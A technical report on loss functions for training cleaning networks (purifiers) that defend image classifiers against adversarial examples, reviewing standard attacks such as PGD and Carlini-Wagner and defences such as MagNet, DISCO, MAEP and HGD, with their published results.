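# Loss functions for training input-transformation defences against adversarial examples

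## Adversarial examples and networks that clean them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration is often too small for a person to see. One family of defences puts a second neural network in front of the classifier and trains it to remove the alteration before the image reaches the classifier. Researchers call this second network a denoiser, a purifier or a pre-processor. In this report, "cleaning network" covers all three terms, and "protected model" means the classifier behind it. What a cleaning network learns depends on its training images and its loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

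Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute this weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose a linear model has n inputs and weights with an average size of m. If an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by the same amount, the output changes by εmn. For a fixed ε, this change grows with the number of inputs, and a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has more than 268,000 of them. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the output mostly cancel out.

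### Measuring a perturbation

If x is the original image and x′ is the altered one, the perturbation is the difference between them. Researchers mostly measure its size with either the L∞ norm or the L2 norm, which Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* for pixel values between 0 and 1. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so limiting it restricts how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

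A perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make under a stated norm. The most familiar is 8/255 in L∞. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps, or about 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale. Moving every value by the full eight steps in a 32 by 32 colour image, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset, gives an L2 distance of about 1.7. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses an L2 budget of 0.5 on the same dataset, which is too small to move every value by 8/255 but allows a much larger change to one pixel. Robustness under one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness under the other.

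*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested defences for AI agents that read web pages and photographs, treated a perturbation budget of 8/255 as imperceptible and one of 64/255 as perceptible. Even at 64/255, two human annotators classified the altered product photos at least as accurately as the clean ones.

### The attacks

An attacker who holds a copy of the model can compute, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the model's classification loss L for the true label y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size in that direction:

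x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x), y))

Here F is the classifier and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack needs only one gradient computation, so it takes very little compute. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a large L∞ budget of 0.25 to raise an undefended network's error rate to 89.4% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

A single step overshoots or undershoots wherever the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α instead, and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget:

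xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(xₖ), y)) )

Π stands for that pull-back, which for L∞ means clipping each value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Older papers also call it iterative FGSM or the basic iterative method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became the standard test.

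Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack starts from a different question. It looks for the smallest change that turns the image into a chosen wrong class t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, the raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. The term f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit, with a minimum value of −κ. Once f reaches that minimum, the optimiser can reduce the loss further only by shrinking the distortion. When κ is zero, the target class only needs to have the highest logit, while a higher κ yields an example that the model misclassifies with more confidence. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w.

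The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the attack never reaches the target class, and if it is too large, the attack adds more distortion than it needs. A binary search finds a value close to the smallest that works. When comparing versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. They tried seven candidates for f, and the worst, the usual classification loss of cross-entropy, produced three times as much distortion as the best.

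PGD keeps the perturbation within a fixed limit, even if the attack fails, while the Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit and keeps enlarging the perturbation until it succeeds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that any classifier should have 0% accuracy against unlimited distortion. A defence's accuracy under Carlini-Wagner therefore means little unless the size of the perturbations is also reported.

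Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because plain PGD can fail for dull technical reasons. Its step size is fixed, and when a model is extremely confident the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, leaving the attack with nothing to follow. AutoAttack runs four attacks with preset parameters and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy.
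- APGD-DLR is the same procedure with another loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this divides the gap between the true class's logit and the best rival's by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the logits changes nothing.
- FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation, as Carlini-Wagner does.
- Square Attack uses random search on the model's output scores and needs no gradients at all.

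In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.00% under APGD-DLR, with the attacker given full access to the model and the same 8/255 budget. Croce and Hein measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published papers, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

### A cleaning network in front of a fixed model

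The cleaning network D processes an image x, and the protected model F classifies the output, so the defended system is F(D(x)). The same arrangement exists outside image classification. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) places a purifier before a system that checks a speaker's identity from audio.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark built from published defences, sorts most of them into three approaches: training a model to classify adversarial examples correctly, detecting and rejecting suspicious inputs, and purifying the input. Cleaning networks take the third approach. Their main competitor is adversarial training, which computes fresh attacks on the classifier throughout training and adjusts the classifier's weights to withstand them. Adversarial training works, but it takes much more computation. Li, Xiao and colleagues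 (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, put the extra computation at 10 to 30 times that of ordinary training, and the owner has to repeat the process for every model that needs protection.

Training D and leaving F unchanged can require less training than adversarial training does. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained their cleaning networks for fewer than 30 passes over 210,000 attacked images, made from 30,000 originals. The adversarially trained model they compared against had needed about 200 passes over 1.2 million images. A trained cleaning network can also protect more than one classifier. Liao and colleagues trained one with the Inception v3 classifier and then placed it before a ResNet, which has a different design. Against attackers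 unaware of the cleaning network, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, the ResNet scored 71.7%, compared with 38.4% without any defence and 72.9% behind a cleaning network trained specifically for it.

This approach also has drawbacks. F remains as fragile as it was, so the defence depends entirely on D. D also processes every image, including the great majority that nobody has attacked, and may destroy detail that F needs. Lin and colleagues measured this effect on questions about text in photographs. One purifier lowered the model's accuracy on unattacked images by 4.0 percentage points when it worked at their native resolution, and by 35.7 points when it first shrank them to 256 by 256 pixels. That purifier was a diffusion model, a type of image generator that adds random noise and then removes it, but any D that blurs small print would have the same problem.

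### Three choices in designing a loss

Leaving aside the architecture of D, most of the training methods fit one template. Training adjusts D to minimise the average of

d( h(D(x̃)), r )

where x̃ is the image that D receives, r is the reference for comparison, h carries the cleaned image into the space where the comparison happens, and d measures the disagreement. The designer has to decide on x̃, r and h.

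x̃ determines what D learns to remove. It may be a clean image, which teaches D to leave harmless inputs alone. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) uses clean images with random noise added, so its network trains without seeing an attack. Liao and colleagues used stored attacks computed on ordinary classifiers without a cleaning network. Li and colleagues computed new attacks on the current F(D(x)) at every training step and minimised the loss on those, a procedure known as min-max training. This takes much more computation than reusing stored attacks, but D then trains on perturbations designed to get past it.

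The reference and the space usually go together, and the common losses take their names from the pair:

| Loss | Reference | Space of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel loss | The original clean image | Pixel values |
| Feature loss | A network's response to the clean image, usually the protected model's | Activations of an inner layer |
| Logit loss | The protected model's response to the clean image | Scores just before the softmax |
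| Label loss | The true label | Class probabilities |
| Discriminator loss | Real images in general | Output of a second network trained to tell cleaned images from real ones |

For a pixel loss, h is the identity and r is x. For a logit loss, h is the protected model up to its last layer, so the error is backpropagated through F to D, although only D's weights are updated. A label loss requires the correct class of every training image, whereas pixel, feature and logit losses require only the clean original. The discriminator loss fits the template loosely, because it measures only whether the output looks real, not whether it matches a particular original. Designers often use a weighted sum of several of these losses, and may feed different inputs to different terms.

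Many papers call the discriminator loss "adversarial loss", while others use that phrase for the label loss on attacked images. The abbreviation "PGD" can also be confusing. In the paper by Liao and colleagues, it stands for "pixel guided denoiser", a cleaning network trained with a pixel loss, so the rows marked PGD in their results refer to this defence, not to the projected gradient descent attack.

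### What the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended system F(D(x)) classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack, and it is meaningful only for a specified attack, budget and attacker. It is an upper bound because someone may find a stronger attack that lowers it.

For cleaning networks, the attacker's knowledge matters at least as much as the choice of attack. In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes x′ against F alone, and the evaluator then passes x′ through D. In a whole-pipeline attack, the attacker has full knowledge of both networks and targets F(D(x)), looking for a perturbation that still works after cleaning. The distinction goes back to work on detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) separates zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries, where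 a limited-knowledge adversary knows how the defence works but has no copy of the trained network.

The gap between them can be wide even for a simple transformation. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which JPEG compression cut the success rate of an attack on a vision-language model from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker optimised through the compression step, the success rate rose to 53.3%. An attacker may not need the exact defence. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), perturbations optimised through one stand-in purifier also worked against other purifiers. But such perturbations do not always work when there is no purifier. In the speaker-verification experiments, attacks computed through the best-performing purifier lost their effect once it was removed. A whole-pipeline attack exploits the combination of D and F, so examining either network alone will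 not reveal the weakness.

Papers' labels for how much the attacker knows about the defence are unreliable. Liao and colleagues describe their main test as "white-box" but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper term. Li and colleagues complained that many papers used the "white-box" label in the same way without acknowledging the problem. Some papers still test only against attackers unaware of the defence. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) runs AutoAttack on the classifier alone, but says so plainly, which lets readers judge the figures accordingly.

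If D is an ordinary differentiable network, an attacker can target the whole pipeline by running PGD on F(D(x)), as on any other model. For defences that contain steps with no useful gradient, the standard tool is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. BPDA uses the real D in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation, often the identity function, when computing gradients. For defences that behave randomly, the standard tool is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which averages the gradient over many random draws of the defence so that the attack works against its typical behaviour.

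Recent evaluations of purifiers routinely use these tools. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports results under 200 steps of PGD with 20 EOT samples, exact gradients through the purifier, and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Exact gradients are hard to obtain for purifiers that apply a large network dozens of times in sequence, because the attacker must store or recompute every intermediate result. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) addresses this memory problem and notes that such purifiers are particularly vulnerable once an attacker computes the gradients accurately.

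## Pixel reconstruction losses

A pixel loss compares the cleaned image with the original clean one, value by value. For an image with n values, the two usual versions are

L1 loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ |D(x̃)ᵢ − xᵢ|

L2 loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ (D(x̃)ᵢ − xᵢ)²

The L2 loss is the mean squared error. The norm used in the loss measures the cleaning network's errors and is independent of the norm that limits the attacker, so a network trained with an L1 loss may well face L∞ attacks.

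Squared error (L2) and absolute error (L1) give different results when several originals could have produced the same input. L2 is lowest when D outputs the mean of those originals, and L1 is lowest at their median. The mean of several sharp edges in slightly different places is a blurred edge, so L2 tends to blur. The L2 gradient also shrinks in proportion to the error, so it corrects small errors only weakly, whereas the L1 gradient has the same size for small and large errors. Adversarial perturbations consist of small changes, which is a reason to prefer L1. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) reports that L1 worked better than mean squared error for its purifier.

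The choice of training images has larger effects. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PuriDefense*, write the pixel loss in a general form, averaged over the training set:

‖x − D(x′)‖ₚ + λ · ‖x − D(x)‖ₚ

The first term trains D to undo an attack, and the second trains it to leave clean images unchanged. According to Guo and colleagues, designers often set λ to zero, which leaves only attacked images paired with their originals, and commonly set p to 1. Other designers drop the first term and train on clean images, sometimes with random noise added, so their networks are not exposed to attacks until they are deployed.

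### MagNet: training on clean images only

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained their cleaning networks without any attacked images. Each network was an autoencoder, which encodes an image into an internal representation and then rebuilds the image from it. Training minimised the squared error between an image x and its reconstruction D(x). For CIFAR-10, they also added Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.025 to the inputs, slightly less than the 0.031 by which an 8/255 attack can change each pixel value.

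The argument for this design is geometric. Natural images fill only a thin region, often called the image manifold, of the space of all possible pixel values. An autoencoder trained on natural images should produce outputs close to the manifold, so it should move an attacked image that lies just outside back onto it. If so, the defence would work even against attacks its designer did not know about. But the loss measures only what D does to clean or randomly noised images, so D has to extrapolate to attacked ones.

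MagNet also had detectors that rejected an input if the autoencoder reproduced it badly or if the classifier's output changed too much after cleaning. Meng and Chen counted a rejected adversarial example as a success, so their scores are not robust accuracy in the ordinary sense. Against an oblivious Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, MagNet scored 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it scored 83.0% against the L∞ version of the attack and 77.5% against the L0 version, which limits the number of changed pixels. MagNet reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

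Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet would survive an attack on the whole pipeline, and accuracy fell to about zero when they ran Carlini-Wagner through the autoencoder and classifier together. They proposed a defence against limited-knowledge attackers, who lack the trained weights. They trained eight autoencoders with an added loss term that rewarded differences between their outputs, and picked one at random for use. Accuracy under attack was then 80% to 82% with the detectors switched off. This figure largely reflects the chance of picking the autoencoder that was attacked, because Meng and Chen computed each attack against only one. The attack nearly always succeeded if MagNet picked the same autoencoder, while accuracy stayed above 90% if it picked another. Since MagNet picks a different one seven times in eight, an accuracy of 92.5% in those cases would give about 81% overall.

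An attacker does not have to guess. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a perturbation that would get past all of them:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Sⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Rⱼ is the attacker's jth cleaning network, Sⱼ is the score from the jth detector, and τⱼ is the score above which that detector rejects an input. The first sum pushes the image into the wrong class t after cleaning, and the second keeps its detector scores below the thresholds. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1 so that the examples would be more likely to work on networks they had not trained. They then tested the examples on a separately trained MagNet whose weights the attack had not used.

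The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Compared with attacks on a classifier without a defence, MagNet raised the average L2 distortion by 37% on MNIST, from 1.64 to 2.25, and by 50% on CIFAR-10, from 0.30 to 0.45. The perturbations were still small. The result suggests that autoencoders trained with the same loss on the same data have largely the same weaknesses, so keeping the weights secret provides little protection.

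*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that the elastic-net attack can defeat MagNet even when the attacker does not know the defence is there. The attack adds a penalty β‖x′ − x‖₁ to the Carlini-Wagner objective, which removes changes to unimportant pixels and concentrates the perturbation on the others. About 90% of the resulting examples on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 fooled the defended system, compared with 10% and 52% for the plain Carlini-Wagner attack. The elastic-net perturbations were larger in L2 (2.80 against 1.48 on MNIST in the most successful setting), which may explain part of the difference. The attack also worked against variants of MagNet, including one that used a different reconstruction error to train the autoencoder. Lu and colleagues trained MagNet themselves and could not reproduce its best published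 results, which may be why even the plain Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded so often on CIFAR-10.

In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a single-layer autoencoder on clean photographs of vehicles with a mean squared error loss. They disturbed test images with Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture that can be made without access to the object detector or the autoencoder. The noise lowered the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and locating objects, from 0.289 to 0.164, and the autoencoder raised it only to 0.170. The autoencoder lowered the version of the score that demands precise outlines from 0.168 to 0.160, which Song and colleagues attribute to lost detail. Their network was tiny, so the experiment is weak evidence about the loss itself, but it fits the objection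 that training on clean images does not directly train D to remove anything.

### Error amplification

A pixel loss can go wrong in another way when a network trains on attacked images. Liao and colleagues trained two cleaning networks for ImageNet with an L1 pixel loss on attacked images and their originals. One was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer, and the other was a U-net, which adds connections that carry fine detail around that layer. Their U-net also predicted the perturbation and subtracted it, so it did not have to reconstruct the whole image.

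The table gives the mean pixel error of the image that reached the protected Inception v3 classifier, followed by the classifier's accuracy. The attacks were oblivious, and their budgets are measured in L∞.

| Cleaning network | Clean images | Attacked, budget 4/255 | Attacked, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000, 76.7% | 0.0177, 14.5% | 0.0437, 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360, 58.3% | 0.0359, 51.4% | 0.0360, 36.7% |
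| U-net | 0.0150, 75.3% | 0.0140, 20.0% | 0.0164, 13.8% |

The U-net was much better than the autoencoder at reducing pixel error, the quantity that training minimised. At the larger budget, it removed more than 60% of the pixel error, yet the classifier was slightly less accurate than with no defence. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-net, but classifier accuracy reached 36.7%. At the smaller budget, the autoencoder doubled the pixel error yet raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%.

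Liao and colleagues traced the problem through the classifier. At each layer l they computed

E = ‖f(D(x′)) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f gives the activations of layer l, so E is the relative disturbance that remains at that depth. They averaged it over 30 attacked images. After cleaning by the U-net, the disturbance was small at the pixels but grew from layer to layer. At the top it was close to the disturbance from the uncleaned attack and much larger than that from random noise. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect.

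In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, two errors of equal size can have very different effects. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and cleaning leaves an error of ±0.01 in every input. If the sign of each error matches the sign of its weight, the score shifts by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, a hundred times smaller. The L1 loss is 0.01 and the L2 loss is 0.0001 in both cases, so neither loss penalises the harmful error more than the harmless one.

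Removing most of the perturbation may not be enough. If D removes 90% of the aligned error, the pixel loss falls by 90%, but the remaining 0.001 per input still shifts the score by 1. Random errors with ten times that pixel loss shift the score by only a tenth as much. An attacker's perturbation is aligned with the model's weights, so a network that subtracts only part of it leaves an aligned remainder. The U-net left such a remainder. When Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation it removed against the true perturbation, the fitted line had a slope below 1.

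The autoencoder's error, by contrast, was about 0.036 whether the input was clean, lightly attacked or heavily attacked, so most of it must have come from the autoencoder's own blurring. Blur is not designed to fool a classifier, and this blur evidently destroyed some of the attack's pattern, but it lowered clean accuracy by 18 percentage points.

The linear model also suggests that the U-net should do better when the attack targets another classifier, since the remainder would then align less with the protected classifier's weights. Liao and colleagues tested this with attacks computed on Inception v4. At a budget of 16/255, the U-net raised accuracy from 41.0% to 55.7%, compared with 48.8% for the autoencoder. For attacks on the protected model itself, they kept the U-net and changed the loss to compare features, logits or labels.

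### DISCO

Error amplification is not inevitable with a pixel loss. Ho and Vasconcelos (2022), in *DISCO*, got good results against oblivious attacks with nothing more than

L = ‖x − D(x′)‖₁

DISCO uses an encoder to compute 64 features for every pixel, and a small network then predicts each pixel's clean colour from the features in the 3 by 3 neighbourhood around it. Ho and Vasconcelos reason that an imperceptible attack leaves the overall structure of an image intact, so DISCO only has to repair local texture. This is much easier than modelling whole images, and DISCO needs just 1.6 million parameters. They trained it on 50,000 pairs of attacked and clean images per dataset. For CIFAR-10, they made the attacked images with 100 steps of PGD against a ResNet-18, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

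Under an oblivious AutoAttack with the same budget, DISCO raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy from 0% to 85.56%, while lowering its clean accuracy from 94.78% to 89.26%. On CIFAR-100, a classifier with DISCO reached 72.07% clean and 67.93% robust accuracy. LIIF, the image-resizing network whose architecture DISCO borrows, gave 94.85% clean and 0.22% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This suggests that DISCO's protection comes from training on attacked pairs, not from its architecture.

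It is unclear why the L1 loss succeeded here but failed for Liao and colleagues. In theory, small images explain part of the difference, because the gap between aligned and random errors grows with the square root of the number of inputs. But DISCO also reached 68.2% on ImageNet, which has larger images, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255. The two studies differ in architecture, training attacks, test attacks and protected model, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

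DISCO's protection varied widely between attacks, even when the attacker did not know about the defence. On CIFAR-10 it kept 82.99% accuracy under PGD, the attack used in training, but only 64.08% under single-step FGSM and 45.49% under MI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum. Two adversarially trained classifiers in the same test scored between 68% and 76% under both FGSM and MI-FGSM.

Ho and Vasconcelos also compare DISCO's 85.56% with the best adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard, one of which scored 66.58% under AutoAttack. This comparison favours DISCO because AutoAttack had full access to the adversarially trained classifier, which was the whole defence, but attacked the classifier behind DISCO as if DISCO were not there.

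DISCO's robust accuracy is much lower against attackers who take the defence into account. Ho and Vasconcelos ran BPDA with a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR-10 and found a robust accuracy of about 47%. Passing the image through DISCO five times in a row raised this to 57.77%. Both figures are probably overestimates, because DISCO is differentiable and an attacker could use exact gradients instead of BPDA's approximation.

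Guo and colleagues attacked the complete system without gradients, by sending it images and reading its output scores. Under Square Attack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, DISCO's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.0% after 200 queries per image and 2.1% after 2,500, compared with 26.6% and 0.9% without any defence. DISCO had scored over 85% against AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. The main change was that the queries now went through the cleaning network.

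*PuriDefense*, the alternative Guo and colleagues propose, uses the same L1 loss. It trains several purifiers and cleans each patch of the image with one chosen at random. Its accuracy was 67.8% after 2,500 attack queries and 84.1% on clean images. The improvement comes from the randomness, which disrupts the attacker's search. An attacker who can make many more queries could average out some of that randomness.

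### MAEP and its comparison of losses

Chen and Lu's purifier, MAEP, starts from the masked autoencoder, a network that learns about images by filling in parts that training has hidden. Let M be a grid with a 1 for every visible pixel and a 0 for every hidden one, and let ⊙ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. The loss is

L = ‖M⊙x − M⊙D(M⊙x′)‖₁ + ‖(1−M)⊙x − (1−M)⊙D(M⊙x′)‖₁

The first term trains D to clean the visible part of an attacked image, and the second trains it to reconstruct the clean version of the hidden part. Every pixel falls into exactly one term, so with the L1 norm the sum is ‖x − D(M⊙x′)‖₁. MAEP therefore uses DISCO's loss but hides part of the input. Chen and Lu hid half of each image during training, in patches of 2 by 2 pixels, but hid nothing when using the trained purifier.

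The tests of MAEP and DISCO were non-adaptive, meaning the attacks were oblivious to the defence. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Purifier trained on | Tested on | No defence | DISCO | MAEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.78%, 0% | 89.26%, 85.33% | 92.30%, 88.73% |
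| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 81.66%, 0% | 69.78%, 76.91% | 73.67%, 76.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 80.85%, 0% | 76.61%, 69.12% | 77.84%, 70.62% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 80.85%, 0% | 77.54%, 70.44% | 77.97%, 73.94% |

MAEP is ahead everywhere except in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Chen and Lu report a robust accuracy for DISCO on that dataset nine points higher than Ho and Vasconcelos did, so small differences between papers mean little.

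The most striking result is that a purifier trained only on 32 by 32 images of ten kinds of object lost just 3.3 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet compared with one trained on ImageNet itself. This supports the view that training with a pixel loss makes D learn local texture, which is much the same across photographs. Chen and Lu also report that the transferred MAEP beat DiffPure, a diffusion purifier trained on ImageNet, by about 75% to 68.60%. These figures are averages of clean and robust accuracy, though the text calls them clean accuracies, and the DiffPure figure comes from another paper.

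The appendix to the MAEP paper compares several other losses on CIFAR-10. Two of them adapt TRADES, which trains robust classifiers by penalising differences between their outputs for x and x′. Here d is the L1 distance, and e(x) is the purifier encoder's internal representation of x.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DISCO: d(D(x′), x) | 89.26% | 85.33% |
| Attacked and clean pairs: d(D(x′), x) + d(D(x), x) | 94.74% | 82.73% |
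| TRADES on pixels: d(D(x), x) + d(D(x), D(x′))/λ | 94.75% | 0.85% |
| TRADES on the encoder: d(D(x), x) + d(e(x), e(x′))/λ | 94.64% | 38.16% |
| Hidden patches first, then d(D(x′), x) | 92.85% | 61.46% |
| MAEP | 92.30% | 88.73% |

When the TRADES loss is applied to pixels, a network that returns its input unchanged makes the first term zero and keeps the second no larger than the already small perturbation divided by λ. The trained defence had almost the same clean accuracy as the undefended classifier and a robust accuracy near zero, which suggests that training ended close to this solution. In principle, the loss has the same ideal solution as training on attacked and clean pairs, since both losses reach zero only when D returns x for both the clean and the attacked input. The difference in results must therefore come from the weight λ or the course of the optimisation.

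The loss formulas alone do not explain the differences in robust accuracy. The second stage of the two-stage masked method uses the same loss as DISCO, but the method's robust accuracy is 24 points lower. DISCO and MAEP also have different architectures, so the table cannot show how much of MAEP's lead comes from masking.

### Does training on attacked images preserve clean accuracy?

Neither DISCO nor MAEP trains on unmodified clean images, and Chen and Lu offer an explanation of why this does little harm. Write the attacked image as x′ = x + δ. Because x and x′ are nearly identical, they argue, D should make nearly the same correction to both:

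D(x) − x ≈ D(x′) − x′

If D cleans well, D(x′) is close to x, and the right-hand side is close to −δ. D should therefore turn a clean image x into roughly x − δ. To test how such images affect classification, Chen and Lu subtracted PGD perturbations from CIFAR-10 images and passed the results to an undefended ResNet-18. Accuracy was 89.94%, compared with 95.16% for the originals. They take this as a sign that the loss maintains clean accuracy reasonably well.

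The check did not involve a cleaning network, so it tests the last step of the argument but not the first, which is shaky. The images x and x′ differ only by δ, but the correction is also about as large as δ, so an approximation with an error of that size gives almost no information about the correction. Rearranging the formula gives D(x′) − D(x) ≈ δ, which means that the perturbation passes through the cleaning network intact. An ideal cleaning network would violate the assumption completely, because it would subtract δ from the attacked image and nothing from the clean one.

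Real networks can come closer to that ideal than the argument implies. The U-net of Liao and colleagues, also trained only on attacked images, changed clean images by 0.0150 on average. At a budget of 16/255, it reduced the error in attacked images from 0.0437 to 0.0164, so it must have changed them by at least 0.0273, which is 1.8 times the change to clean images. A strong perturbation has a recognisable texture that D can learn to respond to. FlowPure, a more recent purifier, left clean accuracy unchanged.

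The assumption can also fail because D is unstable. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) compares denoisers by adding small adversarial perturbations to their inputs and measuring how much their outputs change. The outputs of two widely used networks, DnCNN and Restormer, changed greatly, while those of a network designed to limit such changes hardly changed. An unstable D may correct similar inputs quite differently, and a loss computed only on attacked images does not constrain its output on clean ones.

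The accuracy figures suggest that the assumption is partly true and that this lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with both purifiers was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, by 7.1 points for DISCO and 2.6 for MAEP. Chen and Lu suggest that the networks mainly learn the mapping from attacked to clean images, which would mean that they also correct clean images for an attack that never took place. Clean accuracy also depends on the training attack. Ho and Vasconcelos put DISCO in front of the same CIFAR-10 classifier and measured clean accuracies of 91.96% after training on the basic iterative method, 89.26% after PGD and 84.07% after FGSM. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, so a D that learned to reverse it probably makes larger needless corrections to clean images.

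Adding clean pairs to the training set prevents most of the drop in clean accuracy. In Chen and Lu's comparison, it brought clean accuracy to 94.74%, within 0.04 points of the undefended classifier. Clean accuracy was 5.5 points higher than DISCO's and robust accuracy 2.6 points lower, so the loss with clean pairs had the higher average. Chen and Lu's judgement that this loss "falls short of DISCO" therefore holds only for robust accuracy. For a system that receives mostly clean images and faces attackers unaware of D, the gain in clean accuracy outweighs the lower robust accuracy.

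## Losses on the protected model's features, logits and labels

At a budget of 16/255, the U-net that Liao and colleagues trained with a pixel loss removed most of the pixel error from attacks that targeted the protected classifier. The classifier still did no better than without a defence, because the remainder grew from layer to layer. They responded by keeping the U-net and measuring its errors inside the classifier instead of at the pixels. They named the result a high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD, and tried three losses for it:

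feature loss = ‖fₗ(D(x′)) − fₗ(x)‖₁

logit loss = ‖Z(D(x′)) − Z(x)‖₁

label loss = L(F(D(x′)), y)

As before, Z gives the logits of the protected model F, L is the model's classification loss, and fₗ gives the activations of one of the model's layers. Liao and colleagues used the last convolutional layer for the feature loss. The classifier averages that layer's activations over the image, and a single linear layer turns the averages into logits. Liao and colleagues tested losses on both the convolutional features and the logits because the features carry more information and the logits represent the classification result directly.

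*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest that HGD won, specifies that training changes only D, even under the label loss.

When the protected model F misclassifies a clean image, the feature and logit losses train the defence D to reproduce the mistake, whereas the label loss trains D to correct it. In principle, a label loss could therefore make the defended system more accurate than F alone.

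### Weighting errors by the model's sensitivity

A first-order expansion shows why it matters where the comparison takes place. Let e = D(x′) − x be the error that remains in the cleaned image. If e is small,

fₗ(x + e) ≈ fₗ(x) + J e

J is the Jacobian matrix, and its entry Jₖᵢ is the rate at which activation k changes with pixel value i. In their squared versions, which are easier to compare, the two losses are

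pixel loss = Σᵢ eᵢ²

feature loss ≈ Σₖ ( Σᵢ Jₖᵢ eᵢ )²

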